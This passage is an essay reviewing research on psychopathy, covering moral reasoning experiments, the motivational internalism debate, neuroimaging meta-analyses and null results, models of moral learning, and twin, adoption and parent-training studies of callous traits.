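Ermer and Kiehl tested prisoners on three kinds of rule. Some were about social exchange, where breaking the rule means taking a benefit without meeting its conditions. Others were about precautions, such as wearing a mask around infectious patients. The rest described how things are. Psychopathic prisoners did worse than matched prisoners on the first two kinds but not on the third. Ermer and Kiehl report that differences in intelligence, motivation or general antisocial tendency could not explain this.

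The result for precautions is more surprising, because these rules often protect the person who follows them. It suggests that psychopathic people have trouble reasoning about danger as well as duty. The contrast with descriptive rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people do badly on the descriptive version, which leaves little room for one group to do worse than another. The task also measures how well people spot violations on cards, and someone could be poor at this and still cheat successfully.

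In 1987, Joseph Newman and colleagues gave prisoners a card game that they could quit at any time. Each card won or lost money. The chance of losing was 10% for the first ten cards and rose by 10 percentage points with each further ten, reaching 100% for the last ten. If every win and loss is the same size, a player who stops after 40 cards will on average be 20 wins ahead, while one who plays all 100 will on average be ten losses behind.

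Psychopathic prisoners played more cards than other prisoners and lost more money. The difference disappeared when the game displayed their results so far and made them wait five seconds before playing again. So they could use the information when something made them stop and look at it. Similarly, psychopathic people can work out other people's feelings when asked but seem not to consider them otherwise.

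Hauser and colleagues mention a similar result for regret. Psychopathic people felt regret when they learned that another option would have paid better, but they didn't choose in ways that would avoid it next time. Poor control over movements seems to explain little, because psychopathy correlates only weakly (about 0.14) with poorer performance on tests of holding back or cancelling a response, such as pressing a button.

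The calculating trustee is therefore not a typical psychopathic offender, who might take too much too soon, spend it conspicuously and be in prison while the child was still young. Callousness and imprudence often occur together in these men partly because a high PCL-R total usually requires both. The trustee's patience is no reason to doubt his callousness, but it means that studies of imprudent prisoners may not explain his behaviour well.

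### Whether psychopaths refute motivational internalism

The philosopher Adina Roskies used the phrase "walking counterexamples" for people who seem to refute motivational internalism, and psychopaths are an obvious candidate. The argument runs:

1. If internalism is true, anyone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong has some motivation not to do it.
2. Some psychopaths sincerely judge that harming others is wrong.
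3. Some of these psychopaths have no motivation at all not to harm others.
4. So internalism is false.

Internalists have usually denied the second premise. Following the philosopher R. M. Hare, they say that an amoralist calls an act "wrong" only in inverted commas, meaning that other people call it wrong. Jesse Prinz used Blair's 1995 study to argue that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts and so never make the judgements the argument depends on, as did Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine.

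Twenty offenders were a small sample to support this conclusion, and the later research doesn't establish the second premise either. When the offenders in Aharoni and colleagues' study sorted acts correctly, they may have been using "wrong" in this inverted-commas sense. To find out, an experimenter would need a test of sincerity that doesn't rely on motivation, because using motivation as the test would assume that internalism is true. There is no agreed test of this kind.

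Victor Kumar argued in 2016 that Blair's findings show psychopaths have a partial grasp of moral concepts rather than none. He says they make "proto moral judgments", which don't refute internalism because they aren't full-fledged moral judgements. But he doesn't think this saves internalism, because it still can't explain what is wrong with psychopaths. His position fits the data fairly well, since the differences in judgement are small and mostly a matter of degree. But it may make the original question unanswerable, if there is no fact about how close to a full moral judgement a person's judgement must be before internalism applies to him.

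The third premise is also hard to defend, though it gets less attention. Experiments show that people with psychopathic traits are, on average, less motivated to spare others, not that they have no such motivation. In the shock task, a person with a harm aversion (κ) of just 0.1 for a stranger's pain would still want about 11p for each extra shock. An internalist could say that this is the motivation her theory predicts. But then internalism is compatible with nearly everything the calculating trustee does, since he could feel a faint reluctance and still take the money. If a moral judgement requires so little motivation, internalism can't explain why the loyal trustee leaves the money alone.

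Some internalists make a weaker claim, that moral judgements motivate people insofar as they are rational. Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, argues that the motivational problems of people with psychopathy or vmPFC damage extend to prudence. The men who kept turning over losing cards, for example, presumably wanted to keep their money. If a person is often unmotivated by what he knows is good for him, his lack of moral motivation may reflect a general problem with motivation more than anything about morality. This reply works less well for the calculating trustee, who is perfectly prudent, so he would be a better counterexample than most of the prisoners researchers have studied.

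In *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, Sackris (2021) argues against an assumption shared by internalists and their opponents, that moral judgements form a single kind with a fixed relation to motivation. Many students who read Peter Singer's argument that we ought to give much more to the poor accept it but feel no urge to give. The same students would probably be horrified at the idea of robbing a child. Both judgements are moral, but only the one about robbery reliably motivates them. If this is right, we can find moral judgements without motivation in people who aren't psychopaths, and neither internalism nor its denial is true of moral judgements in general.

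In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris goes further and argues that a person's capacity for moral judgement cannot be impaired while the rest of their reasoning is intact. Such an impairment would require a part of the brain or a set of emotions devoted to moral judgement, and the evidence suggests that neither exists. He adds that if psychopaths simply had weak emotions, they should also struggle to choose food and clothes.

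The conclusion about a moral faculty is reasonable, and it agrees with Greene and Young's view that the brain uses general systems for moral problems. But a fault in a general system can show up mostly in moral life. In the hand-grip experiment, the vmPFC patients were less willing than other people to work for a stranger, but about as willing to work for themselves. Sackris describes a 1997 experiment in which psychopathic men's skin responded less than other men's to pictures of crying faces, but normally to pictures of a snake and a shark. A man like this would have no trouble with everyday choices such as what to eat. He could also agree that theft is wrong, and mean it as far as he was able, while the thought of a victim's distress did very little to stop him from stealing.

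## Whether there is a psychopathic brain

If a victim's distress does little to stop some psychopathic men, their brains should respond to it differently from other people's. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) describes the main theories of this difference. James Blair thinks that in psychopathy the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) fail to link a person's acts with their good and bad outcomes, such as someone else's pain. Both areas should then respond weakly when a psychopathic person sees suffering or considers a wrong. Kent Kiehl's paralimbic hypothesis also implicates several connected areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. Other researchers focus on reward and predict that the striatum will respond too strongly to a possible gain, because the prefrontal cortex does too little to restrain it.

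Blair and Kiehl both relied partly on evidence from patients with brain damage. According to *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), they cited studies in which psychopathic people performed much like patients with vmPFC damage, for example when a previously rewarded choice stopped being rewarded. But these patients rarely have the full set of psychopathic traits, and they judge accidental harms quite differently than psychopathic offenders do.

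### Imagining another person's pain

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) reported evidence for a weak response to suffering in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. They showed 121 male prisoners pictures of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations, such as a finger caught in a drawer or a hand on the drawer's handle. Before each set of pictures, they told the men to imagine that these things were happening either to themselves or to someone else. Thirty-seven of the men scored 30 or more on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), 44 had intermediate scores and 40 had low scores.

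The anterior insula responded more strongly in high scorers than in low scorers when the men imagined their own pain, but less strongly when they imagined someone else's. The amygdala responded in all three groups when the men imagined their own pain, but when they imagined another person's, its response was weaker in men with higher scores for interpersonal and affective traits. A general insensitivity to unpleasant things could not produce this pattern.

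The effect is modest, however. Interpersonal and affective scores correlated at about −0.26 with the amygdala response and −0.27 with the insula response, so they account for only around 7% of the variation in either. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the results of the shock task, in which people with more psychopathic traits cared less about their own pain as well as a stranger's.

The ventral striatum responded more strongly in the high scorers than in the low scorers when they imagined someone else in pain. Decety and colleagues suggest that these men may enjoy other people's distress. That is possible, but it is another reverse inference, and the men reported no enjoyment.

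Other studies of prisoners have produced conflicting findings about what is unusual. Harma Meffert and colleagues also reported in 2013 that psychopathic offenders' brains responded weakly to other people's feelings when they simply watched, but fairly normally when asked to empathise. The men in the drawer experiment responded weakly even when asked to imagine another person's pain. For *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy* (2015), Yoder, Harenski and colleagues showed 88 male prisoners scenes of people harming or helping each other. In one of the two tasks, men high in psychopathy had less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) and part of the striatum when they watched harm than when they watched help. Neither area is central to Blair's theory, and Deming, Griffiths and colleagues record two tests of the vmPFC in that study,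 neither of which found an effect.

### Rewards now and rewards later

Hosking, Kastman and colleagues (2017), in *Disrupted Prefrontal Regulation of Striatal Subjective Value Signals in Psychopathy*, scanned male prisoners while they chose between sooner and later rewards. The review *Neural correlates of aggression in personality disorders* gives the sample as 49 men with an average PCL-R score of 23.5. In men with higher scores, activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, rose more steeply with the value of a reward. When the men were at rest, its activity was also less closely coordinated with that of the vmPFC in those with higher scores.

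In men with low psychopathy scores, stronger coordination between the vmPFC and the striatum went with weaker value signals, as we would expect if the vmPFC restrains the striatum. This relationship disappeared as psychopathy became more severe. Men with weaker coordination also had more criminal convictions.

In Harvard University's *Why psychopathic brains overvalue immediate rewards* (2017), Joshua Buckholtz, the senior researcher, explained that the striatum values actions without much regard to time, and the prefrontal cortex adjusts those values by simulating future consequences. If that adjustment is weak, a person will greatly overvalue an immediate reward.

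This is closer to a mechanism than most findings about psychopathy, because it specifies two parts and how they affect each other. But the evidence is correlational, and Hosking and colleagues scanned the men after their convictions, so a life of crime and imprisonment might have affected their brains. The account also explains recklessness better than callousness. It would fit the prisoners who kept turning over losing cards better than the calculating trustee, who clearly foresees the consequences of theft, including the child's empty fund, but isn't troubled by harm to other people.

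Researchers disagree about which psychopathic traits go with these differences in reward. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* reports that Hosking and colleagues linked them mainly to interpersonal and affective traits. Two other groups linked differences in the striatum or its connections to impulsive and antisocial traits, and another linked them to all kinds of psychopathic trait. If the impulsive traits are responsible, differences in the striatum may do little to explain why one trustee cares about the child and the other does not.

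### The surface of the cortex

Radecki and colleagues studied 804 prisoners, far more than any of these studies did, though they measured the brain's structure and not its activity. They divided the cortex into 360 regions and measured the thickness and surface area of each. After adjustment for age, IQ and the volume inside the skull, men with high scores had more total surface area than men with low scores, by 0.39 standard deviations. A random high-scoring man would therefore have a larger adjusted area than a random low-scoring man about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Average thickness did not differ.

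Radecki and colleagues also tested whether they could predict psychopathy in new people, which few studies of this kind do. They fitted a model to 644 of the men and applied it to the other 160. Surface area accounted for about 8% of the variation in interpersonal and affective scores (95% confidence interval 2% to 13%), and thickness for about 6%. Neither predicted the scores for an impulsive and antisocial lifestyle.

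The relationship with psychopathy therefore looks real, but the theories did not predict it. The paralimbic hypothesis predicts less tissue in the paralimbic areas, and earlier studies had mostly reported less. Radecki and colleagues found more surface area, with the largest increases in those areas. Men with high psychopathy scores also reported less empathic concern, but neither surface area nor thickness was related to concern. The researchers acknowledge that a questionnaire may be a poor way to measure a prisoner's concern for others.

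Findings on cortical thickness also conflict. An earlier study, *Cortical Thinning in Psychopathy*, reported thinner cortex in psychopathic prisoners. Petrova (2026), in *Psychopathic traits linked to a thinner cerebral cortex in men*, describes a new study that also linked psychopathic traits to thinner cortex, in men with and without a history of domestic violence. Radecki and colleagues found 22 regions where thickness was related to interpersonal and affective traits, but in 16 of them the cortex was thicker in men with higher scores.

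### Two meta-analyses with opposite results

Two meta-analyses, which pool studies and can sometimes settle such conflicts, disagreed with each other. In 2018, Timm Poeppl and colleagues pooled scans of brain activity and found that psychopathy was associated with less activity in the right amygdala and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), an upper inner part of the frontal lobes that people use to think about themselves and others. In 2020, Deming and Koenigs pooled 25 studies, found more activity in both regions, and confirmed none of the earlier meta-analysis's findings. Neither meta-analysis found the weak vmPFC response that Blair's theory predicts.

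Deming and Koenigs attribute the conflict partly to methods. Poeppl and colleagues had combined results for particular traits with results for psychopathy as a whole. Their technique also counted each reported point in the brain separately, so a few studies that listed many points could dominate. In Deming and Koenigs's own data, one study of 46 people supplied 109 of the 460 points. Deming and Koenigs reduced this problem by treating each comparison within a study as one unit and giving larger samples more weight.

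Their method is probably better, but it had a serious limitation too. Deming and Koenigs needed comparable studies that had searched the whole brain, so they excluded 68 that had examined only areas chosen in advance. Many of those had examined the amygdala because it was important in the theories. The tasks also ranged from recognising faces to telling lies, and the amygdala might respond too weakly in one task and too strongly in another.

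### 1,573 tests and what the null results mean

Deming, Griffiths and colleagues used a simpler method that let them include both kinds of study. They collected 77 studies of activity and 24 of structure, and counted how often each had found a significant link between psychopathy and the vmPFC, the anterior cingulate cortex or the dmPFC. Of 1,573 tests, 85.4% found no significant link.

The significant results were also scattered. Studies had reported lower vmPFC activity in people with higher total psychopathy scores at 14 points, but only four of these lay mostly within the vmPFC as the reviewers defined it. Tasks that required empathy gave somewhat better support for Blair. Three of the eight studies that tested total scores on these tasks found a weaker vmPFC response. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues advise caution here, because several of the positive results came from one research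 group and probably from overlapping samples.

A null result does not show that an effect is absent, because the study may have been too small to detect it. The chance that a test detects a real effect is called its power. If R is the share of tested effects that are real, and 5% of tests of unreal effects come out positive by chance, then

share of positive results = R × power + (1 − R) × 0.05

so that

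R = (share of positive results − 0.05) / (power − 0.05)

Here the share of positive results is 14.6%. If power was 20%, R is 0.096 / 0.15, or 64%. If power was 50%, R is 0.096 / 0.45, or about 21%. We would therefore expect the same null rate if most of the proposed links exist and the studies usually missed them, or if about four in five don't exist.

Statistical power depends on the size of the effect as well as the size of the study. The studies of vmPFC activity had 63 participants on average, which gives a single test about 20% power to detect a correlation of 0.15 and 50% power to detect one of 0.25. Correlations between brain measures and personality are often small, and Deming, Griffiths and colleagues note that researchers may need hundreds or thousands of participants to find them. Power of about 20% is therefore quite plausible.

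The results from larger studies also suggest that some of the effects are real. If none were real, about 5% of tests should be positive regardless of sample size. For vmPFC activity, 6.4% of tests were positive in the smallest third of studies and 18.3% in the largest third. For the dmPFC, the figures were 6.5% and 22.9%.

But the calculation rests on several assumptions:

- It assumes that researchers reported all their tests. If they left out as many null results as the review counted tests, the true share of positives would be 7.3%, and with 20% power only about 15% of the effects would be real.
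- It treats the tests as independent and gives each the same weight. One study of deception supplied 50 of the 455 tests of vmPFC activity, all null, from just 16 people.
- It assumes a false-positive rate of 5% for every test. Many studies corrected for searching the whole brain, which makes a false positive in any one area rarer. This would raise the estimate of R, but the same corrections also reduce power.
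- It assumes that every test had the same power, although the samples ranged from 9 people to several hundred.

R also includes effects in either direction, whereas the theories predict a particular direction. Of the 49 significant results for vmPFC activity, 34 were reductions and 15 were increases. We would expect about 11 of each by chance, so there is a slight tendency in the direction Blair predicts. The tendency nearly vanished in the largest studies, where 25% of those that tested total psychopathy scores found a reduction and 20% found an increase.

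The results may be mixed partly because psychopathic people differ from each other. A man can reach 30 points on the PCL-R with full marks for impulsive and antisocial conduct and only 6 of the 16 points for interpersonal and affective traits. Radecki and colleagues' high scorers had between 8 and 16 points for these traits. Even equally callous men might be callous for different reasons. An average over such a group could look normal even if each man's brain were unusual in a different way.

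Deming, Griffiths and colleagues think researchers should also consider that psychopathy may have no consistent profile in the brain. If so, the calculating trustee's indifference could still have a physical basis, but we couldn't identify him by comparing his scan with a typical psychopathic one, because there would be no typical one.

### How reviews lost the null results

Many researchers took a psychopathic brain for granted even though most tests had failed to find one. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, offer the explanation that reviews underreported null results. They compared 38 studies of brain structure in psychopathy with 45 reviews and meta-analyses that described such research. Null results made up 64.1% of the 791 results in the original studies, but only 9.0% of the 1,001 results reported in the reviews.

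The gap was especially wide for the amygdala. The original studies reported 13 results, six of them null. The reviews mentioned amygdala results 116 times, but only three of those mentions were of null results. The seven positive results did not all agree either. Four were reductions in size, one was an enlargement, and two concerned the amygdala's shape or a more complicated relationship with psychopathy.

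Reviewers could reasonably skip null results from areas that play no part in any theory, but that would not explain why they omitted those for the amygdala. When Jalava and colleagues excluded studies that had searched the brain without a hypothesis, the share of null results was slightly higher, at 67%. Reviewers who mention only positive results are not necessarily dishonest, since a list of null results is dull and takes up space. But a reader who relied on the reviews would think that about nine in ten results were positive, when the true figure was closer to one in three.

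Lawyers have presented brain scans of psychopathic defendants in court, including at death penalty hearings. Jalava and colleagues found that reviews that recommended using the findings in the justice system were no more accurate than purely theoretical ones.

Jalava and Griffiths also helped write the 2024 review of the medial frontal cortex, so these two critiques do not come from independent groups. But they publish their counts, which a sceptic can check.

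### Whether the scattered findings belong to one network

Jules Dugré and Stéphane De Brito agree that the findings differ in location. They pooled 23 studies comparing 534 people with psychopathy to almost 600 others, and no location appeared in more than two studies. But they argue that different studies may have detected different parts of one connected system. The locations could then look random to anyone who didn't know how they were connected.

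To look for the connections, they used much the same method that Darby and colleagues had applied to brain injuries, but started from the points that the studies had reported. For each study, they used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to map the areas connected to those points. In some places, the maps from 20 of the 23 studies overlapped.

The shared network included parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, the insula and the striatum, but the amygdala and vmPFC were not among its main hubs. It resembled the network that Darby and colleagues had found for brain injuries that preceded crimes. The correlation between the two maps was 0.50, and rose to 0.61 when Dugré and De Brito used only studies of offenders.

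This shows that the findings are compatible with a disturbance in one network, despite the lack of overlap between studies. It doesn't show that such a disturbance exists. The connections were mapped in healthy people, so the method could not test whether they differ in psychopathy. Dugré and De Brito also combined increases and decreases in activity, and they used only significant results, so the many null results did not affect the map.

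Some overlap was likely anyway, because much of the brain is connected to the same few hubs. With 1,000 people, an area could count as connected even if its average link strength was only about 0.16 times the spread between individuals. It is also unclear how closely the network is tied to psychopathy in particular. When Dugré and De Brito compared it with maps of gene activity, it matched sets of genes associated with 98 disorders, including depression and amnesia. When they looked separately at interpersonal and affective traits, which matter most for explaining the calculating trustee, no network reached statistical significance.

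A stricter test would run the same procedure on points from unrelated experiments, such as studies of depressed people or of healthy people doing arithmetic. If those points led to the same network, the network would be a feature of brains in general rather than of psychopathy.

Deming, Griffiths and colleagues are sceptical about single areas, but they too think that connections between large networks are the most promising place to look. Studies of psychopathic people provide some direct evidence for this. Hosking and colleagues found weaker coordination between the striatum and the vmPFC. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking*, a study of female prisoners, found that psychopathy scores were related to how areas worked together, but not to how strongly any area responded to pictures of pain. Finding out whether these differences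 replicate better than those in single areas will require studies large enough to detect them and researchers who report the tests that fail.

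## How the difference between people arises

Even if a large study finds a reliable difference between the brains of callous people and everyone else's, we will still want to know how it arose. Nobody is born with a view about trust funds, so the loyal trustee must have learned at some point that taking other people's things is bad. The calculating trustee either didn't learn this or learned a different lesson, such as that getting caught is bad.

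### Learning that an act is bad

In the simplest account of learning, a child predicts how good the result of an action will be, acts, compares the result with the prediction and adjusts the prediction for next time. The gap between result and prediction is called the prediction error. Lockwood, van den Bos and Dreher (2025), in *Moral Learning and Decision-Making Across the Lifespan*, give the rule as

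new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

where Q is the value the child expects from the action and r is the value of what actually happened. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the expectation.

Suppose a three-year-old expects 4 points of pleasure from snatching a toy. She snatches one and enjoys it as much as she expected, but the other child screams, and her dislike of the scream subtracts 10 points. This makes r −6 and the prediction error −10. With an α of 0.3, the value she expects from snatching falls from 4 to 1. If the same thing happens again, the error is −7 and the value falls to −1.1, so she now expects snatching to be worse than doing nothing. She could learn to avoid a hot stove by the same rule, and the lesson about toys is moral only because someone else's distress is part of r.

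Psychologists call this kind of learning model-free because the child attaches a value to the action without knowing how the action produces its results. Model-based learning requires that knowledge. Someone who knows how the roads connect can plan a new way home when one closes, while a purely model-free learner has to try the other roads.

In 2013, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each argued that this distinction could explain the conflict in trolley dilemmas better than a contest between emotion and reason. Pushing people has usually led to crying and scolding, so pushing acquires a negative value of its own. Throwing a switch has no such history. Someone who thinks about the outcomes instead will see that pushing the stranger would save four more people than it would kill. The distinction could also explain why many people hate pretending to shoot someone with a fake gun, even though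 they know nobody will get hurt.

An act with a bad enough history may even stop occurring to people as an option. This might be why the loyal trustee never considers taking the money. But she has presumably never robbed a child and watched the child suffer, and she makes the same keystrokes whether she is paying school fees or stealing. The negative value must therefore belong to stealing in general, and she has to recognise that this transfer would be stealing. The simple rule doesn't explain how she does that.

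### Learning to spare a stranger

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, tested which kind of learning people use when their choices could hurt a stranger. They analysed data from 36 people, who each made 272 choices in a scanner. In every round, a person first picked one of two pictures. Each picture led to its usual coloured zone about 70% of the time and to the other zone otherwise. The person then picked one of two pictures in that zone, each with a slowly changing chance of producing an electric shock. In some blocks the shocks were for the person choosing, and in others for a stranger. At the end, the experimenters delivered a tenth of the shocks.

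The two kinds of learning lead to different choices after an unusual trip between zones. Suppose you pick the left-hand picture, land in the zone it rarely leads to, and cause a shock. A model-free learner will avoid the left-hand picture next time, because a shock followed it. A model-based learner will pick it again, because it usually leads to the other zone.

People used both kinds of learning. On a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based), they averaged 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger (p = 0.02). The difference arose mainly because, after causing pain, they were quicker to abandon their first choice if the stranger had received the shock, whether or not that choice was to blame. This didn't spare the stranger any pain, since both kinds of learning lead to about the same number of shocks in this task.

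An alternative explanation is that people made less effort to plan for a stranger. Lockwood and colleagues think this is unlikely, because choices made for the stranger showed more signs of model-free learning but no fewer signs of model-based learning. They accept that their experiment doesn't rule it out.

In the scans, the ventral striatum tracked prediction errors about equally for both recipients. A cluster in the thalamus, extending into the upper striatum, responded differently depending on who was at risk. So the brain seems to use one learning signal for everybody's pain and another that depends on whose pain it is.

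The links with moral judgement only partly support Cushman and Crockett's idea. People who relied more on model-free learning when acting on the stranger's behalf more strongly rejected harming one person to help several (r = 0.37), as the idea predicts. The idea also predicts that model-free learning should correlate with condemning acts that feel horrible to perform, but it correlated instead with condemning acts that cause a lot of suffering. These analyses were exploratory and the sample was small, so neither result is secure.

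The balance between the two kinds of learning changes with age. Lockwood, van den Bos and Dreher conclude that model-based learning and thinking about other minds become more influential during adolescence and less so in old age. In one version of the ultimatum game, players of all ages rejected an 8–2 split when the proposer could have offered 5–5. When the proposer had no fairer option, older players accepted the 8–2 split more often than younger ones, apparently because they considered the proposer's options. People over 65 tend to go back to judging by outcomes. During adolescence, people also improve more at learning to win rewards for others than for themselves, while people aged 60 to 80 get worse at learning to win rewards for themselves but not for others.

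Most of these studies compared people of different ages at a single time, so some of the differences may reflect when people grew up rather than their age. The studies also describe changes that happen to nearly everyone, which can't explain why two trustees of the same age differ. But the older adults also differed from one another, and those with the most psychopathic traits were the slowest to learn how to help another person.

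### If another child's scream doesn't hurt

James Blair's theory, first set out in 1995, explains how such a difference could begin. Many animals stop attacking when their opponent signals submission. Blair proposed that people respond similarly to crying and to sad or frightened faces. A child who hurts someone sees the distress, feels bad, and comes to associate the act with the feeling, until even thinking about the act is unpleasant. In later versions of the theory, this link depends on the amygdala and the vmPFC. According to the theory, psychopathy begins when a child finds other people's distress only mildly unpleasant. If the scream takes away 3 points instead of 10, snatching the toy is worth 4 − 3 = 1. Its value settles at 1 however often she does it, so she keeps snatching.

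Joseph Newman's rival theory is that when psychopathic people focus their attention on a goal, they miss information unrelated to it, including other people's distress and their own mounting losses. Some of the best evidence comes from his card game, which psychopathic prisoners played as well as others once it made them pause. A child of this kind may hate screams as much as anyone but be so intent on the toy that she notices only three in ten. On average, snatching is then worth 0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × 4 = 1, the same as for the child who hardly minds screams.

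We couldn't tell these children apart in a playground. *Measurement invariance of the inventory of Callous‑Unemotional traits in different age groups* reports that children under six with callous traits recognise facial expressions poorly and pay less attention to signs of distress. Both theories are consistent with this. To distinguish between the theories, an experimenter has to direct the child's attention to the distress. If inattention is the problem, the child should then react normally.

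Two experiments of this kind support Newman's view. In 2010, he and his colleagues showed 125 prisoners coloured letters, one colour of which warned of a possible shock, and measured how strongly the men startled at a sudden noise. People startle more when they are afraid. Psychopathic men startled normally when their task was to report the colour, but less than other men when they had to attend to something else about the letters. In 2006, Mark Dadds and colleagues found that boys with callous traits were poor at recognising fearful faces, but improved when told to look at the eyes. However, neither experiment measured concern for other people, because the prisoners were themselves under threat and a boy can recognise fear in someone's face without caring about it.

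A 2012 brain-scanning study led by Stuart White supports Blair's view. Young people with behaviour disorders and psychopathic traits had a weak amygdala response to frightened faces even when the task was easy enough to leave them plenty of spare attention. Their scans also showed no sign of extra effort to focus on the task. The experiments in which adult prisoners were asked to imagine or share someone else's pain gave conflicting results.

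Both theories may be partly right, since a baby who gets little from looking at faces will probably look at them less and learn less from them. But inattention explains the calculating trustee poorly, because he has twelve years to notice the child and has to keep her in mind to avoid suspicion.

### Genes and what heritability measures

Researchers who study children usually measure callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt, little concern for others and shallow feeling. To find out how far genes contribute to them, they compare identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of what varies between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, genes are the likely reason. In the simplest version of the method,

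heritability = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

where each r is the correlation between twins' scores. Suppose identical twins' scores for callousness correlate at 0.70 and fraternal twins' at 0.40. Heritability is then 0.60. The environment that twins share accounts for another 0.10, and the remaining 0.30 comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including errors of measurement.

Reviews cited in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* estimate the heritability of callous-unemotional traits at between 36% and 78%. The study itself followed 8,958 pairs of twins from childhood to adolescence. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in children's initial levels of these traits and 43.6% of the differences in how much those levels changed. Most twin studies find that the shared environment contributes little.

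A heritability of 67% means that genetic differences account for about two-thirds of the variation in callousness within a group of people, given the conditions in which they grew up. It does not mean that two-thirds of the calculating trustee's callousness came from his genes. If every child had equally kind parents, parental kindness could no longer explain any of the variation, and heritability would rise even though the genes worked as before.

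Heritability also doesn't show how genes have their effect. A fearless toddler may provoke more shouting, and if the shouting makes him callous, a twin study will count much of the result as genetic. High heritability doesn't make a trait permanent either. Short-sightedness is highly heritable, but glasses correct it.

Genes also seem to matter more for some callous children than for others. Tomlinson and Pezzoli's *Understanding the nature and nurture of callous-unemotional traits* describes two samples of twins, 1,196 American and 13,486 British. In both, the more anxious the children were, the more their callousness depended on experiences they didn't share with their twin. In the larger sample, genetic influence also fell significantly as anxiety rose. This fits the idea that some children become callous in response to adversity, though the researchers did not measure adversity and relied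 on mothers' reports.

### Looking for the genes

Twin studies don't identify particular genes. Genome-wide studies look for them by testing millions of common DNA variants to see which are more frequent in people with more of a trait. In *Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior* (2022), Tielbeek, Uffelmann and colleagues combined data on 85,359 people and found only one location significantly associated with antisocial behaviour, in FOXP2, a gene better known for its role in speech. All the common variants together accounted for 7.7% of the variation in antisocial behaviour, whereas twin and family studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 50%. The figure for common variants was 3.4% in studies that measured the behaviour by degree and 24.8% in data that compared people with and without a diagnosis.

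The gap may be due to rare variants, to combinations of genes that these methods miss, or to twin studies that overestimate heritability. The data may also contribute, since Tielbeek and colleagues pooled measures as different as childhood conduct problems and adult aggression. A smaller study of 3,217 people dependent on alcohol, *Genome-wide association study of antisocial personality disorder diagnostic criteria*, also found a single significant variant, on another chromosome.

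Rule-breaking and callousness are different traits, and the variants that Tielbeek and colleagues detected don't seem specific to either. Many of them are also associated with depression (a genetic correlation of 0.63) and with less schooling (−0.46). The gap between heritability estimates from twins and those from common variants may be even wider for callousness. *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children* (2013) compared the two methods in the same sample of about 2,900 children. The twin method gave a high heritability, as it usually does, but common variants accounted for almost none of the differences between the children.

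### Callous behaviour in adopted children

In most families, parents give a child both her genes and her upbringing. Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, found that parents who were more callous and manipulative were harsher and less warm, and that their children were more callous. We can't tell from this alone whether the harshness or the genes made the children more callous.

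Studies of adopted children can help separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. An American study followed 561 children, typically adopted two days after birth. When the children were 18 months old, researchers filmed each adoptive mother tidying up toys with her child for three minutes and counted how often she praised the child with remarks such as "good job". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers rated the children's callous behaviour.

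Adopted children were more callous if their biological mothers, who had not raised them, reported more severe antisocial behaviour, such as serious crimes. This link almost disappeared when the adoptive mother praised the child a lot. A difference of one standard deviation in the biological mother's antisocial behaviour went with a difference of 0.24 standard deviations in the child's callousness when the adoptive mother gave little praise, compared with 0.01 when she gave a lot.

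Waller, Trentacosta and colleagues (2018), in *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous–unemotional behaviour*, looked for the trait these children had inherited. They showed the toddlers a scary toy dragon. Toddlers who walked up to it tended to have fearless biological mothers and to be more callous nine months later. Waller and colleagues suggest, in line with Blair's theory, that fearless children find other people's distress and their own punishments less arousing, and so learn less from them. Praise again mattered, as fearlessness predicted callousness only in children whose adoptive mothers gave little or average praise.

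This is some of the best evidence that upbringing can weaken an inherited tendency, but the effect was modest. A model that already included the toddlers' other behaviour problems explained 34% of the variation in callous behaviour, and adding parenting raised this to 36%. Praise during three minutes of tidying is a limited measure of warmth, and adoptive fathers' praise made no difference. Biological mothers may also have influenced their children during pregnancy as well as through genes, though the researchers adjusted for problems such as drug use in pregnancy.

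Other adoption studies have not found this kind of protection, although they measured different things. *Early risk for child externalising symptoms* (2024) examined disruptive behaviour in general. Inherited risk and overreactive parenting each predicted it, but neither changed the effect of the other. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* summarises a study of 18,070 Swedish adoptees. Crime among biological relatives multiplied an adoptee's odds of a conviction by 1.5, and crime in the adoptive family multiplied them by 1.3 to 1.4, but again neither changed the effect of the other.

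### Treating callous children

If warmth protects children, teaching parents to be warmer should help those who are already callous. A trial can test this more directly than an adoption study, because researchers decide who gets the training.

Parent training does improve children's behaviour in general. Matthys and Schutter (2024), in *Involving Parents in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents*, cite an analysis of 241 studies in which the training reduced antisocial behaviour by 0.47 standard deviations at first, but by only 0.12 after a year or more. Many of the children in that analysis had no serious problems to begin with. Callous children also improve, according to Tomlinson and Pezzoli, but their behaviour usually remains worse than normal.

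In 2005, David Hawes and Mark Dadds reported a study of 56 boys whose parents were learning to manage their behaviour. Callous boys responded less than the others to time-out and seemed less upset by it, but they responded about as well to rewards. We would expect this pattern if callous children learn poorly from unpleasant experiences.

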